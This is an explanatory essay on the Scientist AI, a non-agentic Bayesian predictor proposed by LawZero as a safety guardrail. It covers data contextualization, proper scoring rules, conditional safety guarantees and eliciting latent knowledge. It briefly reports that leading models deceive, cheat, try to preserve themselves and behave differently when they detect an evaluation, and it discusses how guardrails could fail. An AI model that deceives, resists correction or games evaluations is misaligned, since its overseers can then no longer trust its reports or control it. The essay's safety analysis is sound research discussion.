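# Can AI systems trained only to give honest probabilities provide safety guarantees?

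## What is proposed and what would count as a guarantee

The Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. A person or a program would ask it a question and get back a probability. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern deep learning, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montréal. He and his colleagues hope that such a system could become very capable without becoming dangerous, and that they could prove a limit on any remaining danger. They expect it to help scientists form and test hypotheses. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

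The proposal rests on a distinction between predicting and acting. A predictor takes a question and returns a probability, and it is not trained to bring anything about. An agent chooses its outputs for the outcomes they lead to. For example, a clinic might ask whether a patient will finish a course of tablets when the evidence supports a probability of 60%. A predictor returns 60%, but an agent that earns reward whenever patients finish their tablets may return 95%, because an encouraging forecast makes patients more likely to carry on. The higher number may do some good, but the clinic can't read it as a report of the evidence. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. On this view, the predictor may need detailed knowledge of lying and manipulation to forecast what agents do, but it should not use that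 knowledge to decide which answer would be useful to give.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three components: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning). They argue that a system needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control, so their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the affordances to one kind of output. Limiting the output would provide little protection by itself, because people act on forecasts and a system free to choose its forecasts could use them to influence people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor lacks this freedom because its starting assumptions and data determine one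 correct probability for each question. A trained network only approximates that probability, and much of the technical work concerns what can go wrong when the approximation is inaccurate.

### From oracles to a formal argument

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions, known as an oracle, is older than LawZero. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes work on oracles as trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence. It proposes instead to shape the training so that preferences are very unlikely to arise. Its proponents therefore have to show that training avoids producing a system that would gain by escaping, rather than that containment would hold against one.

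A related dispute concerns "tool" AI, software that people consult before deciding for themselves what to do. Doubters question whether it would remain a tool. A system that runs its own experiments, looks things up and adapts may outperform one that waits for questions, so competing builders have a motive to add those abilities. Doubters can also point out that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user asks what someone with a given goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds the result back in and asks again. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 and conceded that it would turn the Scientist AI into an agent; they look to guardrails, security measures and law to prevent it. In their 2026 paper, they add that tool use and planning can sit in a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the predictor and decides what to release or do, where auditors can read any goals. This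 is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but it does not show that the combined system is safe, and the 2026 argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) took an early step toward that argument in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They asked only whether a system could put an upper limit on the risk of a proposed action without knowing which theory of the world is true. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a much broader paper, which used no equations. They described a world model, which generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They also planned to fine-tune an existing leading model as a temporary guardrail while the longer project went on.

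Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, to pursue the plan. In his founding statement, he pointed to evidence that leading models already deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. He and his co-authors attribute this behaviour to training models to imitate people or rewarding them for results. LawZero's *Research*, a summary of its programme, compares the proposed machine to an ideal scientist who knows the laws of nature, uses them to make predictions and does not care how events turn out.

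The paper of July 2026 turned the plan into definitions and theorems. In the first step, called contextualization, software rewrites the raw sources so that a newspaper's claim that a bridge is unsafe enters the data as a record that the newspaper made the claim. Developers then train the predictor on this fixed dataset to estimate, among other things, whether the bridge is in fact unsafe. Finally, the scaffold releases the answer, withholds it or checks it against the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, so their theorems are about a type of system and not a specific implementation.

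### Degrees of belief and honest reports

A probability in this design measures a degree of belief. Someone who gives a food additive a 10% chance of being toxic does not mean that it is toxic one day in ten. The additive either is toxic or is not, and the 10% expresses how far the evidence supports one answer. The probability before new evidence is the prior; the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For each hypothesis, multiply its prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescale the products so that they add up to one:

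P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

If the 10% is the prior, and a laboratory test comes out positive for 80% of toxic additives and 20% of harmless ones, then after one positive result the products are 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for "toxic" and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for "harmless". The posterior probability of toxicity is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. Someone who forgot the prior might have said 80%. A second, independent positive result raises the probability to 64%.

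In the Scientist AI, the hypotheses are causal theories of how the world works. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable. To answer a question, the ideal predictor averages the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its posterior probability. If the "toxic" theory gives a customer a 50% chance of falling ill and the "harmless" theory gives 1%, then after two positive tests the answer is 0.64 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.01, or about 32%. The calculation ignores how the answer will affect the additive's sales. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest in this sense if the prior, the data and the class of models determine its answer, regardless of what the answer will cause. An honest answer can still be wrong if the prior was poor or the data were misleading.

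Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Of the statements to which a calibrated predictor gives 70%, about 70% turn out true. Training can push a system toward such answers with a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its actual estimate. The best-known example is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A certain and correct forecast scores zero, and every other forecast scores below zero. If an event has a true chance of 70% and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7.

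| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 |
| 60% | −0.632 |
| 70% | −0.611 |
| 80% | −0.639 |
| 90% | −0.765 |
| 99% | −1.389 |

The honest report has the highest expected score, and bold exaggeration lowers the score far more than mild caution does. The slope of the expected score, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, which confirms that the peak is there. The same reasoning works for any other true chance.

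Not every sensible-looking scoring rule has this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A proper rule also loses the property if some outcomes get extra weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose designers put double weight on one class, and they count this weighting as a preference. Under the logarithmic score, if the cases in which the event does not happen count twice, the best report drops from 70% to 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%, although the evidence has not changed.

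The arithmetic also assumes that the report doesn't change the true chance. If a bank's customers panic exactly as much as a forecast suggests, reporting a probability q of a bank run makes the chance of a run equal to q. A report of 50% then has an expected score of −0.693. A report of 100% causes the run and a report of 0% prevents it, and both get a perfect score of zero. A forecaster graded on outcomes it can influence this way can improve its score by making them more predictable. The Scientist AI design therefore grades the predictor against a fixed dataset and keeps the effects of its deployed answers out of the grading.

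Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, who says 50% on half the days and 10% on the other half, is also calibrated if it rains at those rates, and her forecasts are more useful. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, reflects this difference, averaging −0.611 a day for the first forecaster and −0.509 for the second. A calibrated guardrail can be useless for the same reason. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a check that gives every action a 0.1% probability of harm is calibrated, but with a limit of 1% it lets every harmful action through.

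A model can also be calibrated about the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues point out that careful, unbiased inference does not prevent deception when the model infers what people will write. Such a model may estimate very accurately how often writers assert that AI will never surpass humans. That frequency reflects the writers' opinions and motives, and is only indirect evidence of whether the assertion is true.

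### Three kinds of guarantee

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, which provides a modest guarantee. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases, provided that the cases it meets in use come from the same source as the tests. That condition is hard to accept for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can sample every situation it will meet, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues held that evaluations that find no problems provide no safety guarantee at all. They instead want a proved statement that some risk is below a stated level if certain listed assumptions hold. The published work on the Scientist AI contains three kinds of such statement, which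 support quite different conclusions.

The oldest hope is for a guarantee that holds as computation grows without limit. Developers would train the predictor to minimize a measure of error that is zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. If training keeps approaching that minimum as computation grows, the answers approach the posterior. Bengio and colleagues show that, in the limit, the guarded system is then as safe as one that uses the exact posterior, which they have to assume would be safe enough behind its guardrail. Someone who accepts these premises may conclude that more computation eventually makes the system safer, the reverse of what Bengio fears from agents. But the result does not establish how safe a predictor of any given size is. It holds for a system whose error halves with each tenfold increase in computation, and also for one whose error doesn't start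 to fall until computation reaches some astronomical amount. More computation also can't make up for missing data. The predictor approaches the posterior given the available data, so if those data contain too little about some hazard, even a perfect predictor may underestimate it.

A bound on the risk of a single action is meant to help decide whether to allow that action. It should limit the probability of harm under the true theory. Since nobody knows the true theory, Bengio and colleagues derive the bound from a cautious theory among those that the data leave plausible, rather than from the average of them all. Suppose an AI system proposes to open a valve in a chemical plant, the bound is 0.5%, and the operator tolerates a risk of 1%. The guardrail can then let the action go ahead. This result applies only to this action, in this context, and to the kind of harm that the designers specified;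 the next action needs its own calculation. The bound also holds only with some probability, and making it more certain generally means making it higher. If the bound is too high, the guardrail will block actions whose actual risk is tolerable. A bound of 100% would never understate the risk, but the guardrail would block every action.

A developer may also worry that training, while still far from the ideal, has produced a predictor whose errors combine to hide a particular harm. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is meant to address this case. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. At every step of training, they bound the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by taking the initial share of such predictors among those with similar error and multiplying it by the largest factor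 by which training could increase that share. If the bound were one in a million, the developer could conclude that at most about one in a million runs of the same procedure would yield a dangerous predictor. The bound applies to the procedure and does not separately certify the predictor it produced. It also does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes that follow no harmful pattern. Because the risk is calculated from the posterior rather than the unknown truth, the definition of danger can also miss a hazard that the data fail to reveal.

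In practice these results depend on one another. The ceiling on a single action's risk requires correct posterior probabilities, and a neural network will only estimate them. A dangerous predictor would produce low ceilings for exactly the actions that most needed blocking.

All three are conditional statements, so a valid proof does not show that their assumptions hold. In the additive example, suppose the predictor's prior includes only two theories, "toxic" and "harmless", while in truth the additive is toxic only when heated. The laboratory tests it cold. Most results come out negative, the posterior for "harmless" climbs toward 100%, and the calculated risk to customers falls toward 1%, even for those who fry with it. The proof is still valid, but the theorem applies only when the prior gives some weight to the true theory, and here it gave none. If the prior had given even 1% to "toxic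 when heated", a sufficiently cautious check would still find the danger, because cold tests cannot distinguish that theory from "harmless" and the two would keep their relative weights however many tests the laboratory ran.

Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" for what follows from their definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for what rests on experience or informal reasoning. Some of their requirements are instructions that a developer can follow, such as training only on contextualized data. Others are conditions that a developer cannot simply choose to meet, so someone has to find evidence that they hold. Examples are that the models under consideration include a correct one, and that training does not greatly multiply the share of dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues describe their main safety theorem as algebra once a reader grants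 the condition on training, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either of the two quantities in the bound.

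## Preparing data so the model estimates truth, not what people say

A developer building the Scientist AI would have to start with the data, because a model trained on ordinary text learns what people write. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of documents. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the resulting probabilities measure how likely a text is to continue in a certain way, not how likely a claim is to be true. If most documents that discuss whether a herbal tea cures colds go on to recommend the tea, the model learns to assign a high probability to a recommendation. Asking the model "Is it true that this tea cures colds?" doesn't solve the problem, because it still predicts what a person would write after the question.

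*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, attributes the problem to two features of human writing. First, people write for purposes such as persuasion or entertainment, so a model that predicts their words also learns how they pursue those purposes, and may acquire goals of its own as a result. Second, people write things that are false, and a model that takes assertions at face value will repeat them with confidence. Training on more reliable text doesn't solve this. Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica, a language model for science, on about 48 million papers, reference works and related material. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it still made false claims in an authoritative tone and invented references, and its public demonstration closed soon after release.

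### Facts and communication acts

Contextualization is meant to deal with this before training begins. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called it a "truthification pipeline" because it turns a mixture of true and false text into records that are all true. Even a false statement can be turned into a true record of who made it, when and where. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though his claim is false.

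The software first needs statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other. The software then labels measured values, the outputs of programs that have run, and proven theorems as facts. It labels everything else as a communication act and records its source, venue and date.

| Source | Record in the training data |
|---|---|
| Temperature measurements | The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. |
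| A web page | In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed that the Earth accelerates upward all the time, at 9.8 m/s². |
| An expression of taste | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color". |
| An advertisement | The seller's website stated in May 2025: This drug lowers blood pressure. |

*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies to language models the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between uttering words and what a speaker does by uttering them, such as asserting something. A communication act preserves the utterance and leaves open whether anyone should believe the assertion. This also lets developers avoid some philosophical disputes, because people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false can still agree that a certain person said it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value, and they do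 not promise convergence on moral truth.

The two kinds of record are harder to separate than the definition suggests. In his talk, Bengio grouped claims in scientific papers with tweets. The 2026 paper likewise treats scientific theories as communication acts, so that the predictor does not have to accept the current consensus as true. Yet the same paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements. If developers label well-established conclusions as facts, someone has to decide which ones qualify, and the predictor will treat those as certain. If they follow the definition strictly, the labelled facts will be mostly instrument readings, program outputs and theorems. Even instrument readings usually reach a dataset through a person's report,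 such as a table in a journal.

Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm, so how an implementation would draw this line remains open. It would also have to handle nested quotations, such as a newspaper quoting a minister who cites a study, as well as irony, anonymous posts and pages with the wrong date. There is far too much text to process by hand, so a language model would probably do the rewriting, and it could introduce its own errors. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classifies ways a model's output can misrepresent a source document. The model may weaken "proved" to "claims", add a word such as "falsely", or append a correction from its own knowledge. Any of these would damage a contextualized dataset. For example, a record that "the company falsely claimed the drug works" includes the rewriting model's verdict on the drug, which the format is supposed to leave open. Bengio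 and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and they recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where errors remain possible.

### Inferring the truth of a claim

After contextualization, the data show who claimed what, and the truth of each claim becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model infers because it helps explain the data. Suppose a company advertises that its drug lowers blood pressure, and background knowledge gives this claim a probability of 0.2. The company would advertise the drug the same way whether or not it worked, so the advertisements leave the probability at 0.2. Then a trial reports success, which would happen with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the report gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "true" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "false", so the probability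 that the drug works rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67.

A model that imitates text in which 95% of mentions assert that the drug works would assign that claim a probability of 0.95. The contextualized predictor should also give 0.95 when asked whether the next document to mention the drug will assert that it works, but 0.67 when asked whether the drug works. An ordinary language model has no reliable way to tell these questions apart, and the two kinds of wording are meant to provide one.

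Carefully worded data can still lead to the wrong answer if the predictor treats related claims as independent. Suppose a seller has a 90% chance of advertising a drug that works and an 80% chance of advertising one that doesn't. One advertisement then raises the probability that the drug works from 0.67 to 0.69. If the predictor treats twenty advertisements as independent evidence, the probability reaches 0.95, which is the imitator's answer, even though every record in the dataset is true. If all twenty sellers copied one press release, their advertisements should count only once, and the correct probability is 0.69.

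The same point applies to an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, in which the internet fills up with claims that the Earth is flat. They argue that the contextualized records would teach the model more about the people making the claims "without necessarily" leading it to treat the claims as true. This holds if the model learns that the claims share a cause other than the shape of the Earth. Sources and dates make that easier to learn, because copies of a press release, for example, tend to appear together soon after the original.

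### The Explainer

The predictor only gives probabilities for statements it receives, so the design includes a second trained model, the Explainer, to propose latent statements that might bear on a question, such as one about a copied press release. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the predictor the estimator. The Explainer may also propose a structure, such as a chain in which one statement helps to cause the next. The predictor evaluates the statements, and the system averages the resulting answers over several sampled sets of statements.

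In the drug example, the Explainer might propose that the trial's sponsor reports half of its failed trials as successes. Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 0.5 before the report appears. If the sponsor does this, a report of success has a probability of 0.9 when the drug works (0.8 plus half of the remaining 0.2) and 0.55 when it doesn't (0.1 plus half of 0.9). The report would raise the probability that the drug works only from 0.2 to 0.29. If the sponsor is honest, the answer is 0.67 as before. Sponsors who hide failures report more successes, so the report also raises the probability that this sponsor hides them to 0.72. The overall probability that the drug works is therefore 0.72 × 0.29 + 0.28 × 0.67, or about 0.40. A user can see the statement about the sponsor alongside this number and investigate it.

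The Explainer is also used during training. Few records use factual wording, so the predictor would otherwise have little training on it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible causes whenever someone has asserted X. Each time the predictor is trained to explain an advertisement that says a drug works, training also adjusts its probability that the drug does work.

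Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator will judge them, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. The comparison is fair for arguments that contain a false step, but weaker for omissions. If the Explainer never proposes that the sponsor hides failures, the answer may stay at 0.67 when it should be 0.40, even if every statement it does propose gets a sensible probability. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth, and their framework counts this omission as an approximation error. A user who reads the explanation may not notice the omission.

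### Whether "true" will mean true

Including the truth of a claim among the possible explanations doesn't guarantee that it explains anything, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume that, with enough data, facts will typically play a central part in the theories that fit best. Their main argument is that states of the world generally cause human beliefs, which in turn shape what people say. A single fact, such as the boiling point of a compound, can account for sentences in textbooks, patents and laboratory notes that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Facts also constrain one another because they must be consistent, whereas records of what two people said can both be accurate even if the people contradict each other.

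These are good reasons to expect a variable for the boiling point. They are weaker where what people say depends little on the facts, as with the sellers, whose motives fully explain their advertisements. For many texts, informed people's acceptance of a claim is also as good an explanation as the claim's truth. General acceptance influences what textbooks, patents and notes say, and does so more directly than the fact itself. If the predictor learned to treat "X is true" as "informed people accept X", it would answer like a well-read human. Its answers would usually be right, but they would be wrong wherever informed people are wrong, which is where a scientific instrument would be most valuable.

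Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements. They call this semantic anchoring. A statement with a deviant meaning would need a longer description, which would be justified only if it explained the data sufficiently better. For example, suppose a dataset contains 1,000 measured results, and accepted opinion is right about 980 of them. A theory that predicts all 1,000 correctly has an advantage of about 141 bits over one that can only give each accepted opinion a 98% chance of being right. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so this advantage would outweigh a description up to about 141 bits longer.

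In a field without measured results, the advantage is zero, so the predictor has to carry over the meaning of "true" from fields that have them. It might instead learn a mixed meaning, "true" where measurements exist and "accepted" elsewhere. This would lengthen the model's description only by the bits needed to specify the switch, and it might save at least as many bits in encoding the text if writing in unmeasured fields follows opinion more closely than fact.

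To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues also assume that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning that it won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a question unless the data rule it out. Any remaining ambiguity should make the answer less confident. They point out that existing language models handle meaning well. They also argue that a contextualized dataset contains everything in ordinary training text, plus information about sources, so a successful predictor should be at least as competent. But their predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, so it would have to learn the language from its own data, and the argument assumes that it will succeed.

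When an audience member at the talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking that the predictor's latent variables have the meanings a normal language model would give them. This check would catch a predictor in which "toxic" had come to mean something strange. It would help less in separating truth from accepted opinion, because language models learn from text in which the two usually coincide.

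### Eliciting latent knowledge

Confusing truth with informed opinion is a version of a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the task as extracting a model's knowledge of the world when its outputs give incomplete information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contrasts a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

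Suppose a model has processed the raw files of the drug trial and represents internally that a laboratory swapped the vials, while human graders have seen only the published summary. A direct translator answers that the drug may not work, and a human simulator answers that it probably does. The two give the same answers whenever the graders fully understand the case. Training on those cases therefore does not favor the direct translator, and the graders will not notice which one they have.

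Bengio argues that a predictor can be safe without a full solution. He describes the predictor as a classifier that answers "true" when its probability is close to one, "false" when it is close to zero and "unknown" otherwise. It trains on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computation, he argues, it will generalize to other statements that follow from the data. At worst, it answers "unknown" when it could have deduced the answer. The user can still trust a "true" or "false", and a guardrail can block any action whose safety is unknown.

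Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, so Bengio also has the classifier judge whether a probability falls within a given interval. The data may not settle whether an action will cause harm, but the prior and the data together determine whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95. In principle, the classifier can therefore learn to answer these interval questions confidently and correctly.

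The argument depends on the predictor's ignorance producing an "unknown" output, which may not happen when harms are rare. Suppose one proposed action in a thousand is harmful. An exact calculation would give that action a high probability of harm and the others almost none, but the predictor lacks the computation to distinguish them, so it gives every action a 0.1% probability of harm. If the guardrail checks whether the exact posterior probability of harm is below 1%, the predictor can output "yes" with 99.9% confidence, because this is true of 999 actions in 1,000. It would then output "yes" for the harmful action too, instead of "unknown".

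The formal guarantee allows for overconfidence on rare queries. Bengio and colleagues prove that, assuming training converges, the share of queries with unwarranted confidence shrinks toward zero as computation grows, but one query in a thousand is already a small share. They acknowledge this risk when training is finite, and they recommend wider margins and more abstention in safety-critical uses. For rare harms, a guardrail would need to demand much more than 99.9% confidence that an action is safe, and it would block every action until the predictor could tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

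Bengio's argument also relies on the words having their intended meaning. If training had taught the predictor that "harm" means "harm that an inspector would notice", a confident "no harm" could be correct in that sense and still let a hidden harm through. His argument therefore covers knowledge that the predictor fails to report, but not the human simulator, which can give confident answers to a different question. To address the human simulator, the design relies on semantic anchoring and the Explainer. The Explainer has to name the latent statements behind an answer in ordinary language, and their probabilities are used to calculate the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale made up to look plausible would tend to conflict with the predictor's other probabilities, and that training would penalize the conflict.

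They concede that the network might still contain representations that it cannot express in words. They rely on their theorem about the rarity of dangerous predictors to guard against a dangerous process hidden there, and they list the full problem of eliciting latent knowledge as outside the scope of their guarantees. The claim "Safety does not need a full solution" therefore holds only if factual wording keeps its meaning or training rarely produces coordinated, harmful drift.

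### Experiments on truth and assertion

Several experiments suggest that language models represent more about truth than they state. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and Burns and colleagues (2022), who found, without using any labels, directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that models' representations also carry information about the strength of medical evidence that their stated grades do not. Its corpus of 45,134 claims includes 6,962 matched pairs. Each pair consists of a trial's finding, such as that vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo, and the same sentence with the direction reversed. Since both sentences have the same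 style and subject, a method can tell them apart only by the finding itself.

This is encouraging for the Scientist AI, because if a model already represents truth, factual wording can connect to that representation. But the connection needs testing, since these models did not put all of that information into their answers. *MechELK* (2026) addresses this gap by examining a model's internal workings. One of its test sets contains 1,200 factual questions for "quirky" models, which developers have trained to give wrong answers while retaining knowledge of the right ones. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can count how often their method recovers them. A similar test of the Scientist AI would need questions that the researchers can answer but most sources in the training data get wrong.

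Contextualization also assumes that a model can learn what a special form of wording means and apply it to new material. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on this. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make models treat false statements in a prompt as true. They then tested the models on statements outside the training set, including 25 claims that Wikipedia annotators had marked as refuted and 25 altered facts about well-known people, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. They had first checked that one of the original models, Qwen3-8B, rejected these statements when they lacked the tag that marks a statement for belief. Trained models from three families answered questions as if they believed 74% to 100% of the new statements, and did not cite the prompt.

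So a model can learn to treat new statements as true, and the effect extends beyond the material it trained on. This makes it more plausible that the factual wording used in contextualization could work in fields where training supplied few labelled facts. But the models in the experiment used the statements even though they were false, so an error in the factual part of a contextualized dataset might spread into many other answers. The format of a statement also mattered. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief without citing the prompt was 0.77 for sentences and about 0.4 for the same kind of material presented as documents.

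*It's All Training* (2026) tests a marker of confidence instead. Its models learned from synthetic text in which symbols mark individual claims as confident or uncertain, and the researchers compared outputs with mostly confident symbols to outputs with mostly uncertain ones. In a 350-million-parameter model, 35% of claims were accurate in the confident outputs and 25% in the uncertain ones. In a 600-million-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 40%. The markers carried information in three of the four models, and all four made fewer claims when uncertain. But more than half of the claims in the confident outputs were wrong, so the symbols were far from honest probabilities. These models are very small, and larger ones may do better.

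None of these experiments compares a model trained on contextualized data with one trained on the same sources in their original form. Nor does any publication listed on LawZero's research page, although Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment: continuing to train a pre-trained language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI's objective. This would show whether the method improves accuracy and safety relative to ordinary models, but not whether a predictor can learn the meaning of factual wording from scratch, because the pre-trained model would already have learned the language.

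For the assumptions about meaning, Bengio and colleagues propose a set of stress tests. Several of them use minimal pairs, meaning two queries that differ in only one respect. Applied to the drug, with the probabilities from the simple version of the example, they might look like this:

| Test | Pair of statements | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fact against communication act | "The drug lowers blood pressure"; "The next document to mention the drug will say that it lowers blood pressure" | 0.67 and 0.95 |
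| Paraphrase or translation | "The drug lowers blood pressure"; "Taking the drug reduces blood pressure" | Equal probabilities |
| Contradiction | "The drug lowers blood pressure"; "The drug does not lower blood pressure" | Probabilities that add up to one |
| Entailment | "The drug lowers blood pressure and has no side effects"; "The drug lowers blood pressure" | The second at least as probable as the first |

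They also propose testing the model in subjects where its training data was mostly communication acts, and inspecting the Explainer's samples to see whether facts actually provide the explanations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) assembles 110,282 claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge to study how authority and citations sway a model's judgement. A source's name should affect the predictor's answer only as far as the source's record of reliability justifies, and these claims could help test that.

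A predictor that estimates accepted opinion instead of truth could pass many of these tests. It would distinguish "the drug works" from "the next document will say so", because expert opinion differs from advertising, and it would give paraphrases the same probability. The contradiction test might expose it on questions where experts have no view, because they may accept neither a claim nor its denial, so the two probabilities would add up to less than one. But a predictor that estimates what experts would say if they had to choose would pass that test too. A more direct test would train the predictor on sources from before some date, then ask about claims that most experts accepted at the time but that later measurements overturned. We shouldn't expect the predictor to get all of these right, because the earlier data may have favoured the experts' view. But it should be less confident than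 the experts were wherever the measurements already available gave reason for doubt.

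## Training a model to approximate Bayesian probabilities

With the data prepared, a developer needs a training method that moves a neural network's answers toward the posterior. Bengio and colleagues write J for the measure of error that training minimizes. It is never negative, and it must be zero only at the posterior:

J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query (x, y)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, Q(y | x) is the predictor's output and Pₙ(y | x) is the posterior probability given a dataset of n records.

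Scoring a predictor on its training data with a proper scoring rule does not make it approximate Bayesian probabilities when the data are limited. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins. Someone draws one and tosses three heads in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 8/9. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. But a model gets the best logarithmic score on the three recorded tosses by assigning heads a probability of 100%, which amounts to ruling out the fair coin. In ordinary training, too, when several theories fit the data equally well, a network can rely entirely on one of them without lowering its score. A guardrail trained this way might therefore ignore a theory that predicts harm.

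Bengio and colleagues describe J as a weighted average of losses on individual queries, but they do not give a formula for those losses. Building the predictor therefore depends on finding a formula through machine learning and training the model close enough to the minimum of J.

### Why exact calculation is out of reach

Using Bayes' rule to work back from an effect to its cause is often hard, even when it is easy to say how likely the cause is to produce the effect. A doctor may know how often flu causes a fever, but to find the probability that a feverish patient has flu, she has to compare flu with every other explanation, including combinations of illnesses. With 30 possible conditions, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations, and every further condition doubles the number.

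The number of possible theories about what causes what grows even faster. Statisticians often draw such a theory as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. There are 25 such graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to check all the graphs for ten variables. The Scientist AI's theories would cover far more than ten variables and could be computer programs of any length.

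For a single simple theory, a program can multiply the prior by the probability of the data. To turn the product into a posterior probability, it has to divide by the sum of the products for all theories, which is intractable to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods, avoids the sum by moving from theory to theory in small random steps, spending more time on the more probable ones. This can be very slow when two groups of good theories lie far apart and the theories between them fit the data badly. The program also has to start again for each new problem.

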